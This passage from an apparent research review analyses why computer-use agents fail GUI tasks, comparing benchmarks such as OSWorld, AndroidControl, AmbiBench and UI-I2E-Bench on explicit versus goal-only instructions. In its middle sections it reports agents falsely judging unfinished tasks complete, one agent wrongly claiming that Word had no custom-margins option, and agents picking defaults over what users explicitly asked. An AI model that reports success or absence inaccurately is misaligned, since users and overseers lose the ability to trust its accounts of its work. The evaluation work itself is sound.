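- *Procedure knowledge* is about the order of steps and whether a task is complete.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the twelve models, all from 2025. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a small open model trained to operate GUIs.

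| Kind | What the model must identify | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The state of a control | 83.0 | 74.8 | 49.5 |
| Interface | The function of a control | 84.1 | 81.5 | 59.5 |
| Interface | The meaning of the layout | 88.4 | 82.6 | 59.4 |
| Interaction | The screen that follows an action | 74.8 | 49.8 | 22.2 |
| Interaction | The type of action that caused a change | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
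| Interaction | The exact place, direction or text of the action | 45.8 | 43.3 | 34.3 |
| Procedure | Whether the task is complete | 69.5 | 70.3 | 38.7 |
| Procedure | The right order of steps | 95.5 | 91.6 | 55.3 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 73.3 percent. UI-TARS's scores probably understate its knowledge somewhat. Shi and colleagues think its training on GUI tasks made it worse at following the format of the questions.

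The two larger models were much better at ordering steps than at judging whether the work was done. In one question, the task was to remove the Freeform app from the Dock on a Mac, but the screenshots showed that a different app had been removed. Three leading models, including o3, answered that the task was complete, a mistake that would lead an agent to stop and report success.

Questions about ordering steps provide the steps, so a high score on them does not mean that a model can close a concept gap. Such a question about the budget spreadsheet would already contain the words "Protect Sheet", and the hard part of that request is thinking of sheet protection.

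To see whether supplying knowledge helps, Shi and colleagues added written plans to OSWorld requests and gave them to UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

| Plan added to the request | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 27.6% |
| Written by people | 28.2% |
| Written by o3 | 30.8% |

Missing knowledge of the procedure was part of the problem, but the best set of plans removed only about 8 percent of the failures. A plan also contains an interpretation of the request, so it can supply a missing concept as well as missing steps. Even with these plans, UI-TARS failed on more than two thirds of the tasks. This result agrees with the human-plan experiment on websites and has the same limitation, because a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to carry out a plan that a stronger model could.

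For a few tasks, the agent clearly failed because it lacked knowledge. UI-TARS failed all 32 attempts to add a note to a presentation. It kept inserting comments or text boxes, which resemble notes, and never opened the Notes pane from the View menu. It also could not convert comma-separated text to a table, because it did not choose the comma as the separator. When Shi and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge, the model completed these tasks. They picked these tasks because the model always failed on them, so the results show that missing knowledge can be the whole problem, but not how often it is.

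The most direct test turned 39 of the questions into tasks. For example, one question is whether search results are restricted to Japan, and the matching task is to restrict them, which takes one click on a switch. Five models attempted both. A model that had answered a question correctly still failed the matching task 80 to 100 percent of the time, and one that had answered wrongly always failed.

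Shi and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for completing a task. They have strong evidence that it is not sufficient, and they attribute most of the gap between knowledge and success to imprecise clicking. Their evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Two of the five models failed every task, including those where they knew the answer, so their failures after wrong answers don't show that knowledge was necessary. Based on the reported percentages, each of the other three completed at most seven tasks, which is too few to establish that success always requires knowledge.

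### Knowledge that agents misuse

Agents can also fail because of what they know. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, found many such failures in everyday use. Eight blind screen-reader users tried an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, mainly Microsoft Office. At every step, the agent received a screenshot and a text list of the interface's controls.

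The agent ran on GPT-5 and completed 52.5 percent of the commands. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9 and 48.5 percent. The participants avoided some sensitive tasks and stopped trying others after repeated failures, so these rates cover only the tasks they were willing to hand over.

Four people labelled the unsuccessful attempts, and an attempt could have more than one label. The table shows the share of these attempts that received each of the most relevant labels. The last column combines the four other models, using the study's counts.

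| What went wrong | GPT-5 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on a control that was not there, or in the wrong place | 24.6% | 22.2% |
| It did not find a control behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| It followed a remembered procedure that did not fit | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| It lost track of the earlier state of the program | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| It chose a common default instead of what the user asked for | 11.4% | 5.5% |

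The agent misused its knowledge most clearly when it relied on remembered procedures. When a participant asked for a comment in Word, the agent followed Microsoft's documented procedure and went to the Review tab, although the option was also on the Home tab. It also applied Word's procedures in OneNote, where they sometimes failed. Each time, the agent had a list of controls showing the actual layout, so it had the evidence to correct itself. A manual would not have prevented the mistake in Word, because the agent was already following the documented procedure.

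Defaults caused a similar problem. The agent could set a document's margins to "Narrow", which is an option in Word's Margins menu. When asked for custom margins, which require filling in several fields in a dialog, it sometimes chose Normal or Narrow instead, and once reported that Word had no option for custom margins. In Bayesian terms, an agent that picks Normal is behaving as though its prior for the common choice outweighed the user's explicit words.

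GPT-5 completed the most commands, but remembered procedures accounted for about twice as large a share of its failures as they did for the other models. It had 102 such failures, while the other models averaged 58 each. Perhaps a model that knows more procedures has more to misapply. But GPT-5 ran on the participants' own computers, while the other models worked in freshly opened programs. If the participants' programs were set up in unusual ways, standard procedures would have failed there more often with any model.

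Many of the labels could fit either explanation. One participant asked the agent to protect a document with a password. GPT-5 looked for the Protect Document command on the Home tab, but it needed to go through the Review tab. Kodandaram and colleagues count this as acting on a control that was not there. The agent may have misremembered where the command was, or had no idea and guessed, and the record of its actions would look the same in both cases. Asking the model beforehand where the command is, as Shi and colleagues did with their paired questions, would help distinguish the two.

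The agents also dropped conditions that the user had stated, even in very short commands. Told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, an agent might change only the font. GPT-5 dropped a stated condition in 20.6 percent of the commands it partly completed. This is the same fault as the lost constraints in *OSWORLD 2.0*, but hours of accumulated detail cannot explain it here. It doesn't suggest ignorance of the software either, since setting a font size is one of the simplest things Word does.

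Most of these commands named the feature that the user wanted, such as a table, a footer or a comment, so the study provides a good deal of evidence about procedural gaps but much less about concept gaps. The agents did best when a command corresponded directly to an easily identified control. A request to stop other people from opening a letter, without mentioning a password, would have been harder for them.

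### Do agents pursue fewer goals than people?

An agent might know the software and still fall short because it aims to do less than a person would. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with eight sighted and eight blind people on the same 30 tasks. One agent used the mouse and keyboard, and another used a screen reader. Without seeing the task descriptions, a language model grouped the recorded actions into methods, such as opening or editing a file, and then grouped the methods into goals.

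The mouse-and-keyboard agent's final goal matched the one people most often had in 96.7 percent of its runs, compared with 76.7 percent for the screen-reader agent. So when the task is clearly described, an agent using the usual mouse and keyboard seldom pursues the wrong outcome. These percentages don't measure how often the agents achieved the goal.

The mouse-and-keyboard agent did not clearly pursue fewer goals per run than people did. It had 45 distinct goals across 30 runs, an average of at least 1.5, and people averaged about 1.5 or 1.6. The screen-reader agent did pursue fewer, averaging 1.17. The sighted people had more distinct goals in total, 86, but goals per run are a fairer measure because eight people would show more variety than one agent even if each of them did no more than the agent.

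People and agents differed more in the kinds of goals they pursued than in the number. People looked for help online, or closed windows and tabs they no longer needed, and the agents often did neither. It is hard to say how much this matters. An agent that already knows how to do something has no reason to look it up, and many users would not care about a spare browser tab. Not looking for help is more serious when the agent is stuck, because people do it to make up for missing knowledge. The comparison of goals does not separate successful runs from failed ones, so we cannot tell from it how often agents were stuck and did not look for help. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues checked the labels for actions and methods against human annotations, but not the labels for goals.

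In these much shorter tasks, the mouse-and-keyboard agent spent steps on verification more often than sighted people did, which seems to conflict with the missing verification in *OSWORLD 2.0*. But an agent can check its work and still draw the wrong conclusion. Even o3 was wrong on about three in ten of the questions that Shi and colleagues asked about finished and unfinished tasks.

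## How much accuracy is lost when an agent is given only the goal?

Researchers can also measure the accuracy lost to inference with a *paired test*, in which an agent attempts the same task under two wordings, one more explicit than the other. If nothing else changes, the difference in scores is the accuracy lost by having to work out what the vaguer wording leaves out. But the wording is rarely the only thing that changes, and published results range from a loss of more than 50 percentage points to a slight gain with the vaguer wording.

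### Single steps on a phone

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks that many papers on phone agents use. Over a year, 20 annotators carried out tasks in Android apps. For each task they first wrote the goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". They also wrote a short instruction for every step.

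The same recorded step can therefore be used in two tests. The model receives the instruction for that step in the low-level test and only the goal in the high-level test. In both tests, it also sees the current screenshot and the correct actions so far, and it succeeds if it chooses the action the annotator took.

*UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that UI-AGILE-7B chose the right action in 77.6 percent of steps with low-level instructions and 60.6 percent with high-level ones, a loss of 17 points. Newer systems score higher but lose about as much. In *GUI-JEPA* (2026), Wang, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl to compare with their own, much smaller system. The larger model reached 91.0 percent with low-level instructions and 70.9 percent with high-level ones, a loss of 20 points, while the smaller system lost 23 points.

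The papers use different subsets and scoring rules, so only the drop in accuracy within each paper can be compared across papers. Lian and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both teams started from, drops from 68.7 to 50.1 percent when it is given only the goal. A re-evaluation that Wang and colleagues cite shows a drop from 85.0 to 62.9 percent. The model's scores differ by 13 to 16 points between the two sources, but the drops, 18.6 and 22.1 points, differ by only 3.5.

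The high-level score depends on both choosing the right step and carrying it out. Dividing 70.9 by 91.0 gives 0.78, a rough estimate of how often the fine-tuned model picks the right next step from the goal alone. This assumes the model carries out a step equally well whether it chose the step or read it in an instruction.

A loss of 20 points per step compounds over a typical AndroidControl task, which has about five steps. If steps succeeded independently, an agent with 91.0 percent accuracy per step would complete 62 percent of five-step tasks, and one with 70.9 percent would complete 18 percent. Real completion rates could be lower, because a phone does not return the agent to the annotator's path after each mistake as AndroidControl does, or higher, because an agent can reach the goal by a path the annotator did not take.

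The record of earlier actions can make the high-level test easier. According to *ScaleTrack* (2025), some papers describe those actions with the annotators' low-level instructions, and the choice of description affects the score. A model that reads "open the clock app" and "go to the alarm tab" in its history gets a description of the plan so far, which a bare list of taps would not provide.

Agents also make mistakes when an instruction tells them what to do at each step. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that trained on no AndroidControl examples and got 80.4 percent of steps right in the low-level test, which gives such instructions. Before it trained on examples made from video tutorials, it scored 72.6 percent and got only 19 percent of scrolling steps right. Models also have to learn to follow explicit instructions, and a paired test measures the additional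 accuracy they lose when given only the goal.

AndroidControl mainly tests whether a model can work out steps that the user leaves out. In the alarm request, the user mentions the alarm, so the model has to find the steps but doesn't have to infer that the user wants an alarm.

### Faults in the answer key

Part of the accuracy lost when a model is given only the goal comes from the test, which accepts a single recorded action even when others are reasonable. If the goal is to look for a venison goulash recipe, for example, the model could sensibly tap the search bar or start typing, but AndroidControl accepts only typing. A low-level instruction would specify which action to take, so rejecting sensible alternatives lowers the high-level score more than the low-level score.

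In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) changed the benchmark's scoring rule to accept any point inside the control the annotator had tapped, where the old rule required almost the exact point. They then collected the steps that three strong models had all failed, had a language model diagnose the faults and propose corrections, and had people check a large sample of the results. The new scoring rule raised the high-level test score of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general-purpose model, from 61.2 to 71.7 percent, and the corrections raised it to 76.5 percent.

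More than two thirds of that improvement came from the tapping rule, which is unrelated to inferring goals. The rule also does not apply to the losses of 17 and 20 points above, because Lian and colleagues already accepted taps within 14 percent of the screen's width and Wang and colleagues accepted taps inside the correct control.

Correcting the items raised five models' high-level scores by 3.1 to 6.2 points. Some of the corrections were clearly needed. In one, the screen already showed search results for literature, but the action recorded as correct was a left swipe that led nowhere. Other corrections made the test easier rather than fairer. One original goal was to get inspiration from literature artwork by a particular artist on the art site DeviantArt. The corrected version tells the model to explore the Daily Deviations section, which the model was supposed to work out for itself.

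The team's choice of items also pushed scores upwards. They examined only steps that all three models had failed, so they could not find faults that had helped the models. It isn't clear how common the faults are, either. Leung and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the benchmark is faulty, but elsewhere put the figure above 70 percent, which may describe only the steps they had already picked out as suspicious.

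After both changes, models trained to operate GUIs still lose a lot of accuracy when they are given only the goal. This table gives step success rates on the corrected benchmark.

| Model | Low-level | High-level | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 87.2% | 70.7% | 16.5 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 72.7% | 57.5% | 15.2 |
| OS-Atlas-4B | 80.6% | 67.5% | 13.1 |
| Magma-R1 | 88.0% | 75.3% | 12.7 |
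| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5% | 70.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.5% | 76.5% | −2.0 |

For the specialised models, most of the gap remains after the corrections, at roughly 13 to 16 points. This comparison is approximate because Leung and colleagues do not report low-level scores from before the corrections. The nearest available figure is from Lian and colleagues, who found that GUI-R1-7B lost 14.8 points on the uncorrected benchmark. It loses 15.2 points on the corrected one, so the corrections did not reduce that model's loss.

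The larger of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models scores higher when given only the goal than when told which step to take. This is odd, because telling a model the step should not make it worse at taking it. Leung and colleagues do not explain the result. The corrections may have helped the high-level items more, particularly since this model was one of the three whose failures determined which items to correct. Until the result is explained, the rise from about 60 to about 76 percent is weak evidence about the gap, because it comes from a model with an implausible low-level score.

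### Longer tasks

*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test built from 571 longer phone tasks, which average 26 steps. It accepts several short alternative paths when they lead to the same screen, which makes it less prone to the goulash problem. The table shows the share of single steps that agents got right.

| Agent | Step stated | Goal only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
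| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 81.3% | 51.2% | 30.1 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Aguvis-7B | 64.3% | 12.2% | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 38.0% | 6.8 |

Cao and colleagues attribute much of the loss to memory. An agent partway through a 26-step task has to know what is already done to choose the next step, but Aguvis-7B keeps no history. A low-level instruction gives the agent both the step and its place in the task. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Mobile-Agent-E has separate modules for memory and planning and still loses 25 points.

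Gemini got fewer than half the steps right even when the step was stated, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Its small loss is therefore not a sign that it handles goal-only requests well. A paired test works best with agents that do well under the explicit wording.

### Leaving out what the user wants

AmbiBench goes further than these tests by leaving out facts about the outcome as well as the steps. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, begin with a full list of the user's requirements and define the *cognitive gap* as those that the instruction omits:

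G = U \ S(I)

U is the set of requirements, I is the instruction, S(I) is the set of requirements the instruction states, and the backslash means "without". In Sun and colleagues' example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The meal is the *anchor*, the requirement that determines the kind of task. They then write instructions at four levels of clarity.

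| Level | Instruction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | States the meal, drink and ice, and the path through the app's screens | Nothing |
| Standard | States the meal, drink and ice | The path |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." | The path, the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal." | All of the above, and which meal |

The first two levels have no cognitive gap. They differ by a procedural gap, which is small in this example because the Standard instruction still tells the agent to search for the meal, add it to the cart and pay.

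The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 real, mostly commercial apps. GPT-5 plays a simulated user who has the full list of requirements. Agents that can ask questions may put them to this user, who answers only at the Incomplete and Ambiguous levels. The simulated user expresses no preference about anything not on the list and refuses to tell the agent which button to press. A language-model judge decides which requirements the agent has met, and on 100 sampled runs it agreed closely with three human experts.

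AutoGLM, a phone agent that could not ask questions, completed 65.2 percent of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask questions, completed 26.2 percent of the Incomplete tasks. When Sun and colleagues reran the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, this time without letting it ask questions, it completed none of them, though it still met 23.8 percent of their requirements.

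The task counts are small. The published percentages fit a benchmark with 42 Incomplete tasks and 66 at each other level. If those counts are right, Fairy completed 11 Incomplete tasks, and the experiment without questions used only those 11. AutoGLM's average of 35.4 percent over all 240 tasks corresponds to 85 successes, 43 of them on Detailed tasks. If nearly all of the other 42 were on Standard tasks, as the benchmark's design makes likely, AutoGLM completed about 64 percent of the Standard tasks, compared with about 65 percent of the Detailed ones. Leaving out the path would then have barely lowered its success rate.

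A score of zero on Ambiguous tasks is weak evidence that an agent misunderstands users, because the instructions give almost no clues to the preferences being tested. To stop agents from succeeding by luck, Sun and colleagues gave every preference that an instruction might omit a value other than the app's default. If the app defaults to ordinary Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. The instruction "Order a hamburger meal" doesn't indicate that the user wants fish, Coke Zero or a drink without ice. An agent that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would pick the options most people choose and fail the task.

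This report calls this missing information. AmbiBench shows that agents cannot infer what only the user knows, but it doesn't measure how well they infer what they could work out from the information they have. An agent that guesses would do better outside the benchmark, because many real customers would be happy with the default drink. Some guesses are partly right, so agents can meet a fair share of a task's requirements and still complete no tasks.

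Letting agents ask questions did not help much, because they seldom asked any. The four agents that could ask recovered, on average, only 2.4 to 17.7 percent of the missing requirements through questions. Whether an agent should ask in a given case depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

### Clearer requests on the desktop

The tests so far compare wordings that researchers deliberately made vaguer. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) instead made 361 existing OSWorld requests clearer. They ran three agents three times on both the original and clearer versions. They also let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either telling the agent only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong.

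Each cell gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three runs.

| Agent | Original request | Clarified request | Retry, told only of failure | Retry, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
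| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Clearer wording improved GPT-5's results by 10.5 points and Claude's by 2.9. Claude's average gain was not statistically significant, but the number of tasks it completed every time rose significantly. Kimi had significantly more successes per task, but no significant gain in tasks solved every time. An unclear request can therefore make an agent inconsistent as well as wrong, because the agent may interpret it differently in each run. Clarifying the requests did not eliminate inconsistency, since GPT-5 still succeeded in all three runs on only 57.6 percent of tasks.

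Telling Kimi that it had failed improved its results more than giving it a clearer request. Also giving it an explanation raised its average by another 10.4 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5 and 4.2 for Claude. But both kinds of retry depend on someone who always knows whether the task is done, and few users would check five attempts at a task as small as changing a font.

GPT-5 wrote the clarifications from each request and its grading code, adding whatever the code checked but the request did not mention. So the gains combine at least three things: a clearer account of what the user wants, a better match with the grader, and, in some tasks, less work for the agent.

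Clarifying a request can raise the success rate by matching what the grader checks, without better expressing what the user wants. In one task, the user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines where a traveller can apply for a permit to visit Macau, but the faulty grading code accepts exactly three. When the request was changed to three, success rose from none of three runs to all three. The original request was already clear, and the agents that supplied five addresses had followed it. In another task, the user wants to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off the dimming, but the grader instead checks the setting that controls how long the computer waits before it counts as idle. Claude passed only after the simulated user named that setting.

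Some clarifications also completed part of the task for the agent. One request was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table from Google Scholar. The clarified version gives the address of LeCun's profile, lists the six columns in order and explains which publication to choose. Success rose from zero to 100 percent, but the agent no longer had to search for the right page or work out the format from the existing rows.

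In other cases the request really was ambiguous. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to the open document or to every new one. When Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide, it inserted a comment, but the grader expected speaker notes. Shi and colleagues attribute the same mistake by UI-TARS to missing knowledge of the software, while Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues treat the word "note" as ambiguous. Both explanations can be right. LibreOffice uses "notes" and "comments" for different features, which gives someone who knows the program well a good reason to choose speaker notes that a newcomer wouldn't have.

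The team corrected 25 clarifications by hand, 20 because they had made the task impossible and 5 because they had made it trivial. They found these by looking for large score changes, which probably caught most of the damaging ones. Clarifications that gave smaller hints or copied the grader's mistakes could remain. The 10.5 points for GPT-5 are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the accuracy it loses to unclear wording on OSWorld.

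### What a test of the concept gap would hold fixed

None of these tests isolates the concept gap. AndroidControl and *AndroidLens* mostly remove the steps, AmbiBench removes preferences, and the OSWorld clarifications add several kinds of information at once. A better test would use two requests that differ only in whether they name the domain concept.

For the budget spreadsheet, one version of the request could be "Colleagues should be able to fill in monthly spending but not change the totals," and the other could add "Use sheet protection." Both state the whole outcome, neither gives any steps, and no preference is hidden from the agent. People who know the program should read the two versions separately and confirm that the same finished spreadsheet would satisfy both.

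Researchers should grade both versions of the request with the same check, and it should test the outcome rather than the steps the agent took. For the budget, a program could try to edit a total and a spending cell. Researchers should write the check before they write either request. Otherwise, they risk the OSWorld problem, in which the clearer request describes more clearly what the grader checks.

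The file, the software version, the step limit and even the look of the desktop should stay the same. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed features such as the wallpaper, cursor size and icons, Claude's average fell from 70.2 to 67.5 percent. This 2.7-point drop is nearly as large as the 2.9-point gain from clarified requests, although the changes did not affect how the programs worked.

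Each version also needs several runs, and the analysis should count how many tasks change in each direction. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test for this:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here, b is the number of tasks that the agent solves only when the concept is named, and c is the number it solves only when the concept is not named. If b is 20 and c is 8 in a set of 100 tasks, the loss is 12 points and the result is 5.1. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the wording probably made a difference. If b were 52 and c were 40, the loss would still be 12 points, but the result would be 1.6, and chance could easily explain the loss.

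Naming sheet protection gives the agent both the idea and words that appear in the menu. A third version of the request could give only the idea, as in "Lock the cells they shouldn't edit." If agents did as well with that version as with "sheet protection", their difficulty would be in thinking of the operation. If they did worse, part of the difficulty would be in recognising the command under another name, which tests of single controls can measure more directly.

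## Can agents find a control that the request describes in other words?

Suppose an agent has Calc's Tools menu open and must click the command that matches the instruction "Lock the cells they shouldn't edit". The command is labeled "Protect Sheet". This is the simplest case of the concept gap, in which the agent has to find one target on one screen and the instruction doesn't name it. Researchers test this by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction and asking it for a point on the screen. The model succeeds if the point falls inside the control's bounding box.

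### Explicit and implicit instructions

*UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents UI-I2E-Bench, a set of 1,477 instructions that refer to controls on web, Windows and Android screens. The paper calls an instruction *explicit* if it refers to the control directly, as "Click 'Save'" does, and *implicit* if it describes the control indirectly, such as by its position or appearance. For one button on a web page, the paper's system wrote two implicit instructions, "Return to the top of the page", which describes what the button does, and "Click the bottom right corner icon", which describes where it is. About 63 percent of the benchmark's instructions are implicit.

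The table shows how often models found the right control in early 2025.

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 65.8% | 47.1% | 18.7 |
| SeeClick | 37.1% | 19.9% | 17.2 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 |
| OmniParser with GPT-4o | 54.3% | 52.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 8.2 |
| UI-I2E-VLM-4B | 61.9% | 48.3% | 13.6 |
| UI-I2E-VLM-7B | 72.0% | 67.9% | 4.1 |

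Liu and colleagues trained the two UI-I2E-VLM models, the larger one from Qwen2-VL-7B. Another system paired OmniParser, which finds and describes the controls on a screen, with GPT-4o, which chose among them. This pair did almost as well on implicit instructions as on explicit ones, but it did poorly even on the explicit ones, which suggests that GPT-4o could handle the wording but OmniParser missed many of the controls.

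### Generating instructions from interface data

Few people have written instructions for individual controls, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write them:

1. They collected screenshots together with the interface's own description of its controls. From this description, a rule-based program extracted each control's type, text and position. It skipped controls that it could not read reliably.
2. GPT-4o received the screenshot with numbered boxes and the list of controls. It explained what each control does, then wrote one explicit description and two implicit ones, based on the control's function and its neighbours.
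3. GPT-4o then played a user. It chose an action, such as typing a particular name into a field, and combined it with a description to form a short instruction.

The last step addressed the style of the instructions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for them directly, it wrote as an assistant would, with sentences such as "Fill your details in the input field".

The training set contained 9.9 million instructions, including some from older datasets. Training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 18.2 points on explicit instructions and 22.3 on implicit ones. OS-Atlas is a stricter comparison because it used the same two starting models with different training data. With the larger model, the new data raised accuracy above OS-Atlas's by 8.8 points on explicit instructions and 12.1 on implicit ones. With the smaller model, the differences were 10.4 and 8.4 points. The new data therefore improved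 grounding for both kinds of instruction, but helped more with implicit ones only in the larger model.

The UI-I2E-VLM models also had an advantage, because the same process generated their training data and the benchmark. On ScreenSpot, an older benchmark, UI-I2E-VLM-7B and OS-Atlas-7B tied at 82.5 percent.

To see which steps mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 500,000 examples from different versions of the process. It scored 65.8 percent on ScreenSpot with the full process, 54.3 percent without the third step, and 46.9 percent when the "instructions" were just the extracted type and text. Depending on the platform, the full process scored 30 to 41 points higher than that last version on controls with text, but between 3 points lower and 5 points higher on icons. ScreenSpot does not separate explicit from implicit instructions, so we can't tell from these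 scores which step the model learned to handle implicit ones from.

The team checked 1,987 of the generated examples by hand for the benchmark and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the instruction matched no control or the box contained no control. The training set, with 9.9 million examples, was too large to check by hand, so it probably contains many similar errors.

### Does the difference measure implicit wording?

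Liu and colleagues labelled the instructions in UI-I2E-Bench one by one and do not describe pairing an explicit and an implicit instruction for the same control. The explicit and implicit instructions may therefore refer to different kinds of controls.

Much of a model's loss on implicit instructions could come from the types of control involved rather than the wording. UI-I2E-VLM-7B found 86.2 percent of input fields but only 44.4 percent of toggles, such as checkboxes. Instructions for checkboxes may more often be implicit, because a checkbox usually has its label beside it. If the share of toggles were 10 percentage points higher in the implicit group than in the explicit one, and the share of input fields 10 points lower, the model's implicit score would be 4.2 points lower even if wording made no difference. That is enough to account for its whole loss. The same imbalance would account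 for only 2.7 points of UGround's 18.7-point loss, so UGround probably does have trouble with implicit wording.

The implicit group also combines two skills. A model has to know what a button is for to follow "Return to the top of the page", but it has to count to follow "Click the second button on the menu". UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop programs, scores instructions about function and position separately. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for several models, and *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) gives them for MAI-UI-2B.

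| Model | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8% | 34.2% | 14.7% |
| MAI-UI-2B | 41.0% | 41.2% | 10.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 51.7% | 49.6% | 22.5% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 55.9% | 52.8% | 32.3% |

These models found controls described by function about as well as they did with basic instructions, but did much worse when the controls were described by position. Larger general-purpose models also struggle with spatial instructions. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning on interfaces, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 31.3 percent of 994 items right. A low score on UI-I2E-Bench's implicit instructions may therefore reflect poor spatial reasoning as well as trouble linking a purpose to a control.

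### Two instructions for the same control

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a paired test. Claude 3.7 wrote two types of instruction for each control, and people corrected them so that each fitted only one control. A basic instruction describes the control's appearance and position, for example a black magnifying glass on a white circle. An advanced instruction describes its function without visual clues, for example "Search some latest posts". The benchmark has nearly 1,800 instructions of each type, but the counts on each platform differ slightly, so a few controls have only one type.

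UI-I2E-Bench would class many of these basic instructions as implicit, because they describe appearance or position. The difference between basic and advanced scores therefore measures how much scores drop when instructions describe what a control does instead of what it looks like, not how much they drop when instructions leave out the label.

The table averages the published scores over six platforms, giving each platform equal weight. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues and the others from Shi and colleagues.

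| Model | Year | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-7B | 2024 | 78.3% | 54.2% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 2025 | 83.2% | 66.0% |
| UI-Ins-7B | 2025 | 87.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2025 | 89.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2025 | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 2026 | 90.1% | 84.6% |

Models lose less accuracy than they used to when an instruction describes a control by its function. The loss was about 24 points for UGround and is about 6 for BiGrounder. BiGrounder loses almost nothing on phones, and it finds 93.5 percent of Android controls with either type of instruction. Desktop programs such as Calc are still harder. When the instruction describes function, BiGrounder's accuracy drops from 88.6 to 76.0 percent on Linux and from 85.5 to 78.1 percent on Windows.

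UI-Ins and BiGrounder both train a model to produce alternative wordings. UI-Ins restates the instruction from one or more perspectives before choosing a point on the screen. For example, it could restate "search for posts" as "look for a magnifying glass". According to the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), from the same group as UI-Ins, ordinary step-by-step reasoning often makes grounding worse, but this kind of restatement helps.

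BiGrounder, which started from Qwen3-VL-4B, practises in both directions:

1. Given a screenshot and the location of a control, the model writes four instructions for it.
2. The model tries four times to find the control from each instruction. If an instruction strays too far from the original meaning, the original takes its place.
3. An instruction earns a reward only if its meaning is close to the original and at least one of the four attempts lands on the control. The attempts themselves earn rewards for accuracy.

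Similarity of meaning alone is a poor check on generated instructions. The model's version of "Click star to save this page" was "Click the star to follow the repository", which refers to a different star but scored 0.86 for similarity, just above the cut-off of 0.85. Of 300 sampled instructions, 27 were wrong. The similarity test caught 5 of them, while requiring the model to find the control again caught 25.

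Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by less than one point on basic instructions and by 14 points on advanced ones. Its overall MMBench-GUI score rose from 81.2 to 87.5 percent. A version rewarded only for finding controls, and not for writing instructions, reached 85.3 percent, so practice at finding controls accounts for about two thirds of the overall improvement.

### Can general-purpose models point accurately?

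In mid-2025, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 located only 2.9 and 4.7 percent of controls. In October 2026, *PointerBench* reported much higher scores on a test of precise pointing, with 83.2 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 77.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test uses small targets rather than indirect wording, so it does not measure how well the models find controls described by function. The scores do suggest that clicking accurately is now less of an obstacle for the best general-purpose models.

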